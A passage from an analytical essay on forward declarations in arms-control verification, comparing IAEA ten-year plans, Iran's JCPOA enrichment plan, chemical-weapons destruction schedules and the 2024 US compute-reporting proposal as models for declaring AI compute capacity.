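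Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. If two friends are trying to meet and one says she is going to the station, the other should believe her, because she would gain nothing by lying. The same is true of much of what the IAEA wants to learn from plans. A government that wants its new reactor to open on schedule has good reason to tell the agency the reactor's type, so that the right monitoring equipment is ready.

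Communication gets harder when the sender wants the receiver to be slightly wrong. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information the sender can still convey. Their model fits a declaration of AI compute quite well. Suppose a state plans to build between 0 and 10 gigawatts of data centers, and the verifier thinks every figure in that range is equally likely. The verifier wants an accurate estimate, but the state wants the estimate to be 1 gigawatt too low, because a higher figure brings more inspectors.

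Exact declarations fail here. If the verifier believed them, a state that planned 8 gigawatts would declare 7. The verifier would learn to add 1 to every figure, the state would respond by declaring 6, and soon the verifier could learn nothing about the state's plans from the figures.

A vaguer declaration can work. Suppose the state says only whether its plans are "modest" or "large", with the dividing line at 7 gigawatts. The verifier's best estimate is then the middle of the declared range, which is 3.5 gigawatts for a modest plan and 8.5 for a large one. A state that plans 8 gigawatts and wants the verifier to believe 7 will truthfully say "large", because the resulting estimate is only 1.5 gigawatts higher than it wants, while saying "modest" would make the estimate 3.5 too low. For the same reason, a state that plans 5 and wants the verifier to believe 4 will truthfully say "modest".

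The line has to be at 7 because a state planning exactly 7 gigawatts wants an estimate of 6, which is halfway between the estimates for the two categories, 3.5 and 8.5. In general, if the state wants an estimate *b* gigawatts below the truth, the line falls at 5 + 2*b*. When *b* reaches 2.5, the line is at 10, the "large" category is empty and the declaration carries no information. When *b* is 1, there can be at most two categories, because a third would give some states a reason to lie.

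This argument partly supports the word "general". Where interests differ a little, a broad statement may be all that a verifier could believe, and demanding precise figures that can't be checked would only produce false precision. But general plans fail when interests are sharply opposed. A government with a secret weapons programme wants the IAEA to believe that the programme doesn't exist, so its plan carries almost no information. Plans from cooperative states remain useful for budgets and training. Of the Secretariat's two reasons for the clause, the argument therefore weakens assurance about current activities much more than long-term planning.

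Even the good result depends on the verifier reading the declarations. If the verifier ignores them, officials have no reason to choose carefully between "modest" and "large", and the declarations are then not worth reading. A government that returned "No change" every year and never received a question might reasonably suspect that the verifier was ignoring its declarations.

### The price of a false plan

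Defenders of the clause can reply that a ten-year plan isn't quite cheap talk, because the IAEA keeps it on file for consistency checks and later evidence may contradict it. Rockwood said the IAEA wanted to find such mismatches early so that it could settle them or raise the alarm sooner. A state that submits a plan with little detail can also still face questions on other grounds. Under the IAEA guidelines, the declarations are not meant to limit the agency's right to information under the rest of a safeguards agreement.

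How much this deters a dishonest state depends on how much the lie would add to the penalty for what it is hiding. If the discovery of a secret weapons programme would bring sanctions and isolation that the government counts as a loss of 100, and the chance of discovery is 30 percent, the expected loss is 30. If having submitted a false plan would add 2 to the loss after discovery, the expected loss rises to 30.6, which is too small an increase to change the government's decision.

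The plan matters more if it makes detection more likely. If comparing it with trade records and satellite images raised the chance of detection from 30 to 35 percent, the expected loss would rise to 35.7. Almost all of that increase comes from the higher chance of detection, so the reply depends on whether the plan is specific enough for other evidence to contradict it. A plan for "two light-water reactors and no enrichment" might be specific enough, but "continued development of peaceful nuclear energy" is consistent with nearly anything an inspector could find.

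A second reply is that a government has to collect information before it can declare it, and so learns about its own industry. The Protocol as a whole provides some evidence for this. In the 2006 interview, Rockwood said Japan's submission ran to about 6,000 pages and took extraordinary effort. Small countries with no nuclear programme asked the IAEA what they should do, and the agency responded with training courses and help setting up national offices. Rockwood described a large burden at the start and a high return later.

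The ten-year clause may not deserve much of this credit. A country with many nuclear sites must describe every building on them, which could account for many of Japan's pages. The approval condition also spares ministries most of the research, since an office presumably already knows what it has approved. Draft 1 demanded all national plans, which would have forced governments to go and ask about them. A compute clause could do the same if it required a national total, because a ministry can't add up planned data centers without contacting the companies and electricity suppliers. The government would benefit from collecting this information even if it told the verifier very little.

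Defenders can also point to confidentiality. Rockwood said there would be no Protocol if the IAEA had not dealt with states' worries about their information, and the agency revised its secrecy rules during the negotiations. A government can tell the IAEA about a site it hasn't yet announced at home, which would make the declaration more than a copy of the public strategy.

A government may also exaggerate its plans in the published strategy to impress investors and play them down in the declaration to avoid inspections. A difference between the two documents would then give the verifier something to ask about. But officials can foresee this, and the safest course for a cautious ministry is to copy the published text into the declaration so that nobody can accuse it of inconsistency.

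### What the IAEA model would bring to AI

Much of the debate about an "IAEA for AI" concerns inspections and enforcement, but some of the objections also apply to plans. Wasil studied how the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) handled suspected violations. The IAEA has no power to punish a state, while the OPCW can suspend a state's privileges or expel it. For more serious penalties, both rely largely on the United Nations Security Council and individual governments, so the major powers strongly influence the outcome. After Syria violated the chemical weapons treaty, the OPCW suspended some of its privileges in 2021, but Russia supported Syria and the Council took no stricter measures.

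A state with such a protector has a smaller expected loss than in the earlier calculation. If the loss from discovery is 20 instead of 100, a 35 percent chance of discovery means an expected loss of about 7. The problem would be worse for AI, because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have a veto in the Council.

The nuclear precedent is weakest for these countries. Rockwood recalled that other states refused to approve the model text until the five nuclear-weapon states had promised to conclude protocols of their own. The American protocol has nearly the same wording as the model but excludes matters of national security. The Russian and Chinese protocols give inspectors no access and cover only activities connected with states that don't have nuclear weapons. These limits make some sense for a system meant to stop new countries from getting the bomb. An agreement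 on AI compute with the same limits would be of little use, because the largest builders would have to declare the least.

Wasil also warns that agreements depend on who is in power. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took effect in 2016, and the United States left it in 2018 under a new president. A ten-year plan would span two or three American presidencies, so an honest declaration by one administration may be a poor guide to what the next will do. Annual updates partly address this by letting a new government amend the plan, but the verifier then learns only the current government's policy, which is often in a published strategy already.

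States may also find it harder to agree on what an AI declaration should cover. They created the IAEA after the Second World War had shown what atomic weapons do, whereas Wasil notes that experts in 2024 still disagreed about whether, when and how advanced AI might threaten global security. The nuclear clause refers to "the nuclear fuel cycle", and officials in every country should know which activities that means. Without similar agreement on which uses of AI are dangerous, a treaty might require only plans to build computing capacity in general, and states would not have to say what they intended to use it for.

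Wasil doesn't reject the IAEA model. International inspectors gave governments technical information about Iran that they could use in negotiations, even though the agency had no enforcement power. A plan for AI compute could be useful in the same way. If a major power declared 5 gigawatts by 2030 and its rivals then counted 9, they could confront it with its own figure at the next round of talks. They couldn't do this if it had declared only that it would remain a leader in AI.

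## The case for short-term, numerical and binding plans

If a rival confronts a state with its declared figure of 5 gigawatts, the state can answer that its plans have changed. Under a clause like the nuclear one, that answer would be enough. A third view of forward declarations is that this problem is real but comes from how the clause is drafted. On this view, plans inform a verifier if they give quantities, cover a short period and bind the state, so that departing from them is a breach.

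These conditions remove the excuses that make a general plan hard to test. Officials who declare what they will build in the next six months can't easily claim that their policy changed, because the contracts already exist. If the plan gives quantities, the verifier can measure how far events have departed from it. If the plan is binding, the verifier doesn't have to prove that officials lied when they wrote it. In the earlier example of two states with identical plans, finding the enrichment would be enough to show a breach.

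Governments have tried versions of this idea for Iran's enrichment programme and for chemical weapons, and the US Commerce Department proposed one for AI in 2024.

### The enrichment plan in Iran's nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), and six powers and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions in return. Annex I of the deal required Iran to keep to a long-term plan for enrichment and enrichment research, and to submit that plan in its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. The annex doesn't specify which item of Article 2 of the Protocol the plan belonged to, though the ten-year clause is the obvious place.

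The IAEA had to confirm every year that the nature, scope and scale of Iran's enrichment were in line with the plan, a duty it does not have for ordinary ten-year plans.

Iran submitted the plan on 16 January 2016, the day it began applying the Protocol provisionally, and the IAEA listed it as complete that same day, according to *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2016). Iran did not wait the usual 180 days, because the plan was one of the steps the IAEA had to verify before the sanctions were lifted.

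The public already knew most of the limits for the first ten years. Iran could run no more than 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, the IR-1, at its main plant in Natanz. For 15 years it could not enrich uranium above 3.67 percent or hold more than 300 kilograms of the enriched material. The published text was much less detailed about how many centrifuges Iran could run after year 10.

The confidential plan filled that gap, and in July 2016 a journalist obtained it. *AP Exclusive* (Jahn, 2016) reported that the new machines would let Iran enrich at more than twice its rate at the time. Two weeks later the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that had also seen the plan, printed the plan's sections in *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016).

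| Years of the deal | Production machines | More advanced models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Up to 5,060 IR-1 | Tests of single machines and small groups |
| 9 and 10 | Up to 5,060 IR-1 | Parts for up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 a year, without rotors |
| 11 to 13 | Rising to between 2,500 and 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 | One test cascade of up to 150 IR-6 and one of up to 84 IR-8 |
| After 13 | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

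A formula set the number of machines within the range of 2,500 to 3,500. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), and a better centrifuge does more of them in a year. Iran could install 3,500 machines if the IAEA's data showed that an IR-4 did 3.6 SWU a year or less, but only 2,500 if it did 5 or more. Between those ratings, the number fell in proportion. At 3.6 SWU each, 3,500 machines would do 12,600 SWU a year, and at 5 SWU each, 2,500 would do 12,500, so the formula held total capacity almost constant whichever machine Iran chose. The parties could revise the numbers every eight months as performance changed.

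A plan for AI compute would need a similar formula, because a count of chips means little unless the verifier knows what each chip can do. But the Institute found a flaw in the Iranian formula. The permitted number of centrifuges stopped falling once each one's output passed 5 SWU a year, so centrifuges that produced 6 would have given Iran 15,000 SWU a year, a fifth more than intended, without breaking the plan.

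The plan also called for capacity to grow at a roughly steady rate of nearly 2,500 SWU a year, from about 5,060 at the start of year 11 to about 12,500 at the end of year 13. Inspectors could therefore have expected about 7,500 at the end of year 11 and 10,000 at the end of year 12. If they had measured 10,000 at the end of year 11, they would have known that Iran was a year ahead of its plan.

Outsiders used the numbers to estimate the "breakout time", meaning how long Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb. The Institute added the two test cascades, for a total of 14,567 SWU a year, about three times the 2016 capacity. It estimated a breakout time of four months, compared with the official 12, but conceded that simple scaling might give too short a time. Jahn's figure was six months or less. According to CBS News, an American official said the time would fall gradually, largely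 because of the limit on Iran's uranium stock. The estimates disagreed, but they gave the two sides specific figures to debate.

### Weak words and strong monitoring

The plan contained numbers, but its wording was loose. The deal described Iran's undertakings in the plan as "voluntary commitments", and Iran Times (2016) read the plan as a unilateral document outside the negotiated deal. The Institute noted that the six powers had approved the plan's contents, but couldn't see what they could do under the deal if Iran sped up its plan after year 10. Iran also had to keep its centrifuge production "consistent" with the plan, but nobody had defined "consistent". By mid-2016 there was already disagreement about how many spare parts the requirement allowed.

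It was also unclear when year 11 would begin. Press reports and the Institute put the start in early 2027, but the Institute also counted the first year from January 2016, which would mean year 11 began in January 2026. A clause that binds a state to yearly figures should therefore use calendar dates.

The monitoring was much stronger than anything the Protocol provides for a ten-year plan. Inspectors could visit the Natanz plants daily, and they used electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. They also tracked the production of rotor tubes and bellows, which are essential centrifuge parts. In 2016 the IAEA put the cost of its extra work in Iran, including the Protocol, at €9.2 million a year. That February it reported that Iran's enrichment was in line with the plan, and it repeated the finding in a later report (IAEA, 2016).

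After the American withdrawal, Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. According to a later IAEA report quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, some of Iran's enrichment was "not in line with the plan". Iran was moving three production cascades of advanced centrifuges into the main plant at Natanz, and in November 2020, year 5 of the plan, it connected the IR-2m cascade. Under the plan, those machines were to stay in storage until year 11.

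In a rare public example, the IAEA compared Iran's activities at Natanz with its declared plan and found a departure. The finding needed a precise plan, because a general plan to develop enrichment would have covered the new machines. It also needed inspectors at Natanz, and Iran soon restricted them.

The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) records that on 15 February 2021 Iran told the agency it would stop applying the Additional Protocol and the deal's monitoring measures in eight days. Iran called all of them voluntary. The IAEA's Director General replied that one of them, the early supply of design information, was a legal obligation that Iran couldn't change alone, but he made no such claim about the Protocol or the enrichment plan. The IAEA (2021) had already warned Iran that without the measures the agency might be unable to keep reporting facts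 about the programme.

### How long the penalty took

On paper, the deal had a severe penalty. A party with a complaint could take it to a joint commission, then to ministers or an advisory board, and finally to the UN Security Council. The Council would vote on whether to *continue* lifting sanctions, and if no resolution passed within 30 days, the old sanctions would return. The whole process would take 65 days if each stage used its full time and the ministers and advisers worked in parallel.

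This reversed the usual effect of the veto. A single permanent member could bring the sanctions back by blocking their continued suspension, and no other member could stop it.

Sanctions returned more than six years after Iran first exceeded the limits. The Security Council's earlier resolutions applied again from 28 September 2025, according to an IAEA Board resolution quoted in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026). Iran, Russia and China dispute that the resolutions are in force. The delay was due more to politics than to procedure, because the European governments preferred to negotiate and the United States had already left the deal.

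By then the plan had little practical meaning. Israeli and American strikes in June 2025 had destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and more attacks followed in February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported in June that Iran had sent no updated Protocol declarations since February 2021. If the plan's year 11 began in January, Iran's capacity was due to start growing in 2026. The restored resolutions instead require Iran to suspend all enrichment, and the agency can't tell whether it has.

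Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reported on 19 November that the agency's only inspections in the preceding quarter were at the Bushehr power station. A draft memorandum between the United States and Iran called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Five months later, however, inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites.

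### Destroying chemical weapons by schedule

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, requires states that own chemical weapons to destroy them while OPCW inspectors watch. Its rules on plans are in the Verification Annex. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* points out that this annex has the same legal force as the main articles.

Each state that owns chemical weapons first submits a general plan for the whole destruction programme. The annex requires far more detail in this plan than the IAEA's ten-year clause does. The state must give the types and approximate quantities of weapons it will destroy each year at each existing plant, and at planned plants if possible. It must also name and locate the plants, estimate the cost and describe anything that could delay the work. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, checks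 the plan against the treaty's deadlines and consults the state if the plan doesn't meet them.

The state must then submit a more exact plan at least 60 days before each year of destruction begins. The plan gives the quantity of each type of weapon the state will destroy at each plant, with dates, and includes a schedule for construction work, equipment tests, operator training and planned shutdowns. Within 60 days after the year ends, the state reports what it destroyed and, where appropriate, explains any shortfall.

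If the year runs from January to December, the plan is due by 2 November and the report by 1 March, sixteen months later. By then, the OPCW has received the plan, watched the destruction and compared the results with the plan. Over the same period, the IAEA may only just have learned of a newly approved reactor programme.

The deadlines for the most dangerous weapons were also numerical. For a state with 10,000 tonnes of them when the treaty took effect, they worked out like this:

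| Deadline | Minimum share destroyed | Tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2000 | 1 percent | 100 |
| 29 April 2002 | 20 percent | 2,000 |
| 29 April 2004 | 45 percent | 4,500 |
| 29 April 2007 | 100 percent | 10,000 |

A state that only just met each target would have had to destroy 1,250 tonnes a year between 2002 and 2004, and then more than 1,800 a year until 2007. A state that was on schedule in 2004 could therefore still finish late. States could ask to extend the interim and final deadlines, but the treaty allowed no extension beyond 29 April 2012.

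No state that had declared a stockpile by then met the 2007 deadline. Albania, which had less than 17 tonnes, missed it by under three months. Russia didn't destroy its first 1 percent until 2003, three years late, and finished in September 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, more than sixteen years after the original deadline and eleven years after the last date the treaty allowed.

In December 2011, when it was clear that Russia, the United States and Libya would miss the 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, the treaty's member states told them to finish as soon as possible, set completion dates and report regularly on progress, but imposed no penalty. Money, engineering and local opposition to burning nerve agents caused much of the delay, and few suspected Russia or the United States of using it to keep weapons. A breach of a binding plan can be innocent, so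 a verifier still has to work out why it happened.

The plans did give the OPCW an accurate idea of how late each country was. But the chemical weapons regime had an advantage that plans for AI compute lack. Each owner declared its full stockpile at the start, inspectors counted it, and the only acceptable final figure was zero. A plan to build data centers has no fixed starting point or agreed end.

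### What chemical companies expect to make

The Convention's rules for ordinary industry are a closer parallel because, like AI chips, many chemicals that could go into weapons also have large civil uses. Phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War, is now used to make common plastics. It is on the Convention's Schedule 3, which lists chemicals that industry makes in large quantities.

Under the *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities related to such Chemicals*, a state must declare each site with a plant that made more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical last year or expects to next year. The forecast is due 60 days before the year starts. It gives expected output in bands, the lowest being 30 to 200 tonnes and the highest more than 100,000 tonnes, so a company needn't reveal its exact sales. For Schedule 2, a list of riskier chemicals with fewer civil uses, the thresholds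 are lower and the state must give expected amounts and production periods.

Companies change their plans when orders change, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for this. If a company decides to start an additional declarable activity during the year, the state must declare it at least five days before the activity begins. The state avoids a breach by giving this notice and does not need the OPCW's permission.

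A compute agreement could copy this almost directly. Each autumn, a state would declare, in bands, the data-center capacity it expected to switch on in the coming year. It would declare any addition before the new chips drew power. An undeclared data center would then be a breach even if the owner had decided to build it only a month before.

These forecasts also cover private plans, which governments kept out of the nuclear clause unless an official body had approved them. The Convention obliges states to pass the laws they need to carry it out, so a government can't excuse a missing declaration by saying that a company didn't report its plans. The Convention came into force in the same month that Committee 24 agreed the text of the Additional Protocol, so governments at the time were willing to collect forecasts from private industry, at least where a treaty listed the chemicals and set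 thresholds. An agreement on AI compute would need comparable definitions, with more frequent revisions as chips improve.

### The American proposal of 2024

In an October 2023 executive order, President Joe Biden directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models or acquiring very large computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security ran a pilot survey and then published a proposed rule on 11 September 2024.

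The rule had two thresholds: a training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a cluster with a theoretical peak of more than 10²⁰ calculations per second for AI training, whose machines were linked at more than 300 gigabits per second. The leading AI chip of the time, Nvidia's H100, could do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second at a precision common in training. A cluster therefore needed about 100,000 H100s to reach the second threshold, and at 2 kilowatts each they would draw about 200 megawatts. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to qualify.

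Each quarter, a company would have to notify the bureau if it was doing either of these things or planned to within six months. Notices would be due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. The bureau would then send questions about the company's current and planned work, its security measures and its safety test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After reporting once, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm that each quarter for almost two years.

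A large training run can take less than six months. A cluster exactly at the threshold would need 10⁶ seconds, or under 12 days, to do 10²⁶ calculations at full speed, and 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent of its peak. A company that decided on such a run on 20 April, started on 1 May and finished before June would not have to tell the bureau until 15 July. Even quarterly notices can therefore arrive after a run has ended, whereas the five-day rule for chemicals would have required notice before this one began.

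The proposal also bound companies less than its deadlines suggest. A company that reported a cluster and then cancelled it would not have broken the rule. The offence was failing to report. Under the Defense Production Act, the law behind the rule, the penalty was a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial to a company spending billions on a cluster, but the prospect of prison would probably have made its executives take the rule seriously.

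Opponents argued that the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to secure supplies for the military, didn't authorise permanent oversight of a mostly civilian technology. Others objected to the burden of quarterly reports and to the risk of a leak, since one government office would hold the training plans and security details of every leading AI company. The fixed thresholds were also a problem because they would cover more companies as chips became faster and cheaper.

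The comment period closed on 11 October 2024. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule, and the proposed reporting schedule never took effect. The proposal is therefore evidence of what officials thought they could ask for, but no reports were completed, so it is unknown whether the answers would have been useful.

### The plans compared

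| Regime | Horizon | Unit | Who declares | Who checks | If events depart from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year clause | Ten years, with annual updates | None required | The state | IAEA, mostly by comparison and letter | The state updates the plan |
| Iran's enrichment plan | 13 years, in stages | Centrifuges and SWU | Iran | IAEA, with continuous monitoring | A dispute process, with a possible return of sanctions |
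| Chemical weapons destruction | One year, within a ten-year schedule | Tonnes | The state | OPCW inspectors on site | The state explains shortfalls and needs an extension to miss a treaty deadline |
| Chemical industry forecasts | One year | Tonnes, often in bands | The state, with company data | OPCW, by inspecting some sites | The state gives five days' notice of additional activities |
| US proposal | Six months, every quarter | Calculations, in total or per second | The company | Commerce Department | No penalty if the company reported correctly |

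The evidence for including quantities in plans is stronger than the evidence for penalties. In Iran and in chemical disarmament, outsiders could see clearly from the numbers that a state had departed from its plan. But the penalty for Iran came six years late, and the states that missed the chemical disarmament deadlines received none. Making a plan binding may still be worthwhile because it gives inspectors a reason to be present. The IAEA had to check Iran's plan every year, and governments paid it to do so.

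If a plan sets yearly steps, a short horizon matters less than supporters of the third view assume. Iran's plan covered 13 years, but the IAEA could check the machines installed in 2020 against that year's limits.

### Why states may refuse or pad their figures

Binding numbers are much harder to agree on. Committee 24 would not accept even the locations of planned sites in a clause that committed nobody to building them. Iran accepted numerical limits in return for sanctions relief, after intensive negotiation with the United States, and the limits applied only to Iran. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had already agreed that every country with chemical weapons would destroy its whole stockpile, so they never had to decide how much each could keep. Negotiators on AI compute would have to decide that immediately if the declared figures acted as ceilings, and neither Washington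 nor Beijing is likely to accept automatic sanctions against itself.

The industry forecasts avoid most of this difficulty because they require a state to give notice but don't limit what it builds, so they are the most promising model for a first agreement. The verifier would lose the power to object to a large expansion, but it would know about it beforehand.

If the figures do act as ceilings, states will want room to grow. Suppose a government expects to have between 4 and 8 gigawatts of AI capacity in five years, with every figure in that range equally likely. Exceeding its declaration would harm it nine times as much per gigawatt, through penalties and lost trust, as declaring capacity that it never builds. Its best choice is then to declare 7.6 gigawatts, which it has a 10 percent chance of exceeding. Declaring slightly more would have a one-in-ten chance of avoiding the larger harm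 and a nine-in-ten chance of incurring the smaller one, so the expected gain and loss are equal.

The government's middle estimate is 6 gigawatts, so the declaration contains 1.6 gigawatts of padding. That is enough to run 800,000 undeclared chips, at 2 kilowatts each, without contradicting the plan. If the government had to declare only one year ahead and expected between 4 and 5 gigawatts, the same reasoning would lead it to declare 4.9, and the padding would shrink to 0.4 gigawatts, or 200,000 chips. This reduction in padding is a better argument for a short horizon than the removal of excuses.

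In this calculation, the government will declare the full 8 gigawatts if declaring unused capacity is free. An agreement could discourage such padding by charging each state for inspections in proportion to the capacity it declares. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent, because it normally requires owners to pay for the inspection of their own stockpiles and destruction plants.

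The Institute feared that Iran would treat hundreds or even thousands of extra centrifuges as "consistent" with its plan, since it intended to reach 100,000 SWU per year after year 13, eight times the level planned for the end of that year. Keeping those machines in storage would have let Iran expand quickly once the limits ended. A compute agreement that counted only chips in use would similarly let a country stockpile chips in warehouses.

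Binding plans can also end when the agreement behind them ends. Iran ended the monitoring in eight days, and the American proposal lapsed when a new president took office. The Chemical Weapons Convention has lasted longer because it is a treaty with no end date, and a state must give 90 days' notice before leaving. Its deadlines slipped by years, but the duty to destroy the weapons and report progress continued until the United States had destroyed its last declared munition.

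Such a collapse is more damaging in one respect when plans are short-term, because they expire sooner. When Iran stopped the monitoring in February 2021, the IAEA still held a plan that ran until 2029, though Iran had already abandoned much of it. If the agency had relied on six-month declarations, its last declaration of Iran's intentions would have expired by August.

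## How specific states' nuclear plans have been

Each of the three views assumes something about what states write under the ten-year clause. Sceptics expect a few vague sentences, while supporters expect entries more like Ruritania's, which name sites and reactor types. Outsiders can seldom check, because the Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to keep declarations confidential and governments rarely publish their own. In Britain, it is an offence for the nuclear regulator to disclose the information it collects for these declarations, except in circumstances listed in law.

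The common description of ten-year plans as vague is mostly a guess. A draft of the first American declaration contained many specific entries, but public evidence doesn't show what is typical of the more than 130 other states with a protocol in force.

An actual declaration is the best evidence, even if it comes from only one country. Officials' accounts of preparing declarations come next. National guidance is weaker because it shows what a government asks companies for, not what it sends to the IAEA. Published energy strategies are the weakest evidence of what declarations contain, but they help show whether a detailed declaration gives the IAEA any new information.

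### How the American draft became public

The US Additional Protocol entered into force on 6 January 2009, so the first declarations were due on 5 July. A US law required the president to report the list to Congress, and Barack Obama sent a draft on 5 May. Congress had it printed as *The List of Sites, Locations, Facilities, and Activities* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2009). The ten-year plans take up 30 of its 266 pages, compared with 148 for current government-linked research.

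The Government Printing Office also put the document on its website. According to *Publication of House Document 111-37 on U.S. Nuclear Sites*, a review by the office's inspector general (Ogden, 2009), news outlets began reporting on 2 June that this was a mistake. Apart from site maps and similar additions, every page of the list was marked "Highly Confidential Safeguards Sensitive". That was the IAEA's category, while the American government considered the information sensitive but unclassified.

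The office took the document down, but copies survived elsewhere. Congress's audit office, the GAO, investigated and reported that the release did not appear to have damaged national security, according to *List of U.S. nuclear facilities declared to the IAEA under Additional Protocol* (2017), a post by IPFM, a group of independent nuclear experts. The other nuclear-weapon states had not published their lists.

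The United States made its declaration in 2009, and in March 2010 the White House's *Letter from the President to Congress Concerning Declarations to the IAEA* (2010) submitted additions and deletions to the declared list. The final wording of the ten-year plans may differ from the draft, so the draft is good evidence of how much detail officials intended to give but weaker evidence of exactly what the IAEA received.

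### What the thirty pages contain

The plans in the draft have about 70 entries, and the amount of detail varies greatly between them.

| Plan | Place | Date | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watts Bar reactor, Unit 2 | Named site in Tennessee | Completion in 2013 | 1,165 MW(e) |
| Bellefonte reactors, Units 1 and 2 | Named site in Alabama | Only the date of the 1974 construction permits | 1,235 MW(e) each |
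| National Enrichment Facility | Eunice, New Mexico | Start-up in the third quarter of 2009 | Enrichment up to 5 percent, no annual capacity |
| Store for used fuel at the Fermi power station | Named site in Michigan | None | None |
| New uranium mill | Yavapai County, Arizona | Licence application expected in October 2010 | None |
| Research for the Next Generation Nuclear Plant | Several named laboratories | Reactor first running in 2021, if funds allow | None |

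One way to judge an entry is by whether an analyst could observe something that would contradict it. The Watts Bar entry easily meets this standard. It names the owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, and records the board's decision in August 2007 to finish the reactor. If a satellite image had shown an idle site in 2011, the IAEA would have had good reason to ask about the completion date.

The entry for the Fermi store is much harder to contradict. It gives the power station, the company and the purpose, but no date, so an empty plot would have been consistent with the plan throughout the ten years. At least 13 other entries for used-fuel stores have the same form. The IAEA can use them to plan, since they show where to expect new stores, but they are little help with a consistency check.

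The American enrichment entry names the town, company, technology and starting date, but omits the plant's annual enrichment capacity, a quantity on which Iran's long-term plan depended. A reader could tell from the entry that a centrifuge plant was about to open in Eunice, but not whether it would fuel one reactor or twenty.

Many of the research entries describe programmes with milestones. For example, the government planned to study how existing reactors age so that they could run for more than 60 years, with targets for 2009, 2012, 2014, 2016 and 2020. Several such entries end with the warning that the schedule is "subject to the availability of funds". An analyst can compare these targets with later declarations, but the government can attribute a missed target to a lack of funds.

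Other research entries would fit the sceptics' description. In one, an Energy Department office plans to continue its nuclear data programme at Brookhaven National Laboratory to provide information for reactor designs. The entry sets no target, so only the closure of the programme would contradict it.

In the draft, officials also use the column to refer to other declarations. An entry on fast reactors, which can use plutonium as fuel, refers to more than two dozen entries in the declaration of current research, and some of those refer back to the plans. With these links, the IAEA can see which laboratories are already working towards a planned reactor. It can also notice a plan with no supporting research, which is the kind of comparison the Secretariat had in mind in 1996.

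Joint projects also allow the IAEA to compare countries' declarations. The American plan to develop low-enriched fuel for research reactors lists work in Belgium, Germany and Canada, among others. All three had protocols of their own, so the IAEA could look for the same work in their declarations. The draft also includes plans for Russian reactors to use up surplus weapons plutonium with American help, with one reactor starting in 2012 or 2013. Russia's narrower protocol would probably not have required it to declare these plans.

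### Mines without an application

The NNSA, the agency responsible for much of America's non-proliferation work, summarises the ten-year clause as a duty to declare "official" plans (NNSA, 2020). The 2009 draft went well beyond that.

It lists at least 15 uranium mines, mills or expansions for which the companies had not yet applied for a licence. In most cases the company had sent a letter of intent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the civil regulator, and the entry gives the month when the NRC expected the application. For one project in Sweetwater County, Wyoming, the company had not sent a letter.

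The draft treats some of the government's own ideas in the same way. It includes the possible restart of a test reactor in Idaho, noting that officials had not decided whether to go ahead but that the reactor could be running within the ten-year period. Some plans extend past that period, which ended in late 2018. The reprocessing entry, for example, mentions a prototype fast reactor expected in the 2020s.

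This suggests that the approval condition need not keep early private plans out of a declaration. A government can report more than the clause requires, and the American government could easily do so because the companies had already written to a regulator. Under the condition, though, a government that wants to report little could leave out all 15 projects without breaking the rule.

An early plan is also less certain, and the draft generally makes this clear. For example, "The NRC anticipates an application in March 2011" is a modest statement that a reader can check, and it is more accurate than listing a new mine without qualification, which would have sounded more certain.

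### Mistakes and old information

Some of the detail is unreliable. The draft lists the planned mill in Arizona and several planned mines under "enrichment of nuclear material", although a mill only extracts uranium from ore. The Protocol's list of fuel-cycle stages for research doesn't include mining, so officials may have picked the wrong item from a limited list. Anyone who read the descriptions would have seen the mistake, but an analyst who sorted the entries by stage would have counted far too many American enrichment projects.

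The information was also old, since it described the position as of 3 November 2008, eight months before the declaration was due. The NRC had expected at least three of the uranium applications to arrive during those months, in December, March and June. Officials might have updated these entries in the final version, but the form allows a declaration to be specific and still out of date.

### Why the United States may be unusual

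The most specific entries in the US plan, Watts Bar 2 and the plant at Eunice, were already under construction. By then, a state without nuclear weapons would have owed the IAEA design information on both and dropped them from its ten-year plan. The United States generally owes design information only for plants that the IAEA selects for inspection, so it had reason to keep them in. Without such projects, a typical plan would contain fewer firm dates and sizes.

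The United States also risked little by being open. The IAEA does not need to find out whether it has a weapons programme, and several government departments had checked the list to keep out anything directly important to national security. IPFM considers it the most transparent of the nuclear-weapon states. The draft shows that officials can fit a great deal of detail into the form, but a government with a secret to protect would choose what to include for different reasons.

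A good first declaration does not guarantee good updates, since "No change" is a valid answer in later years. A full set of American updates would show whether officials kept correcting the dates of 70 projects or gradually stopped.

### One complaint among twenty states

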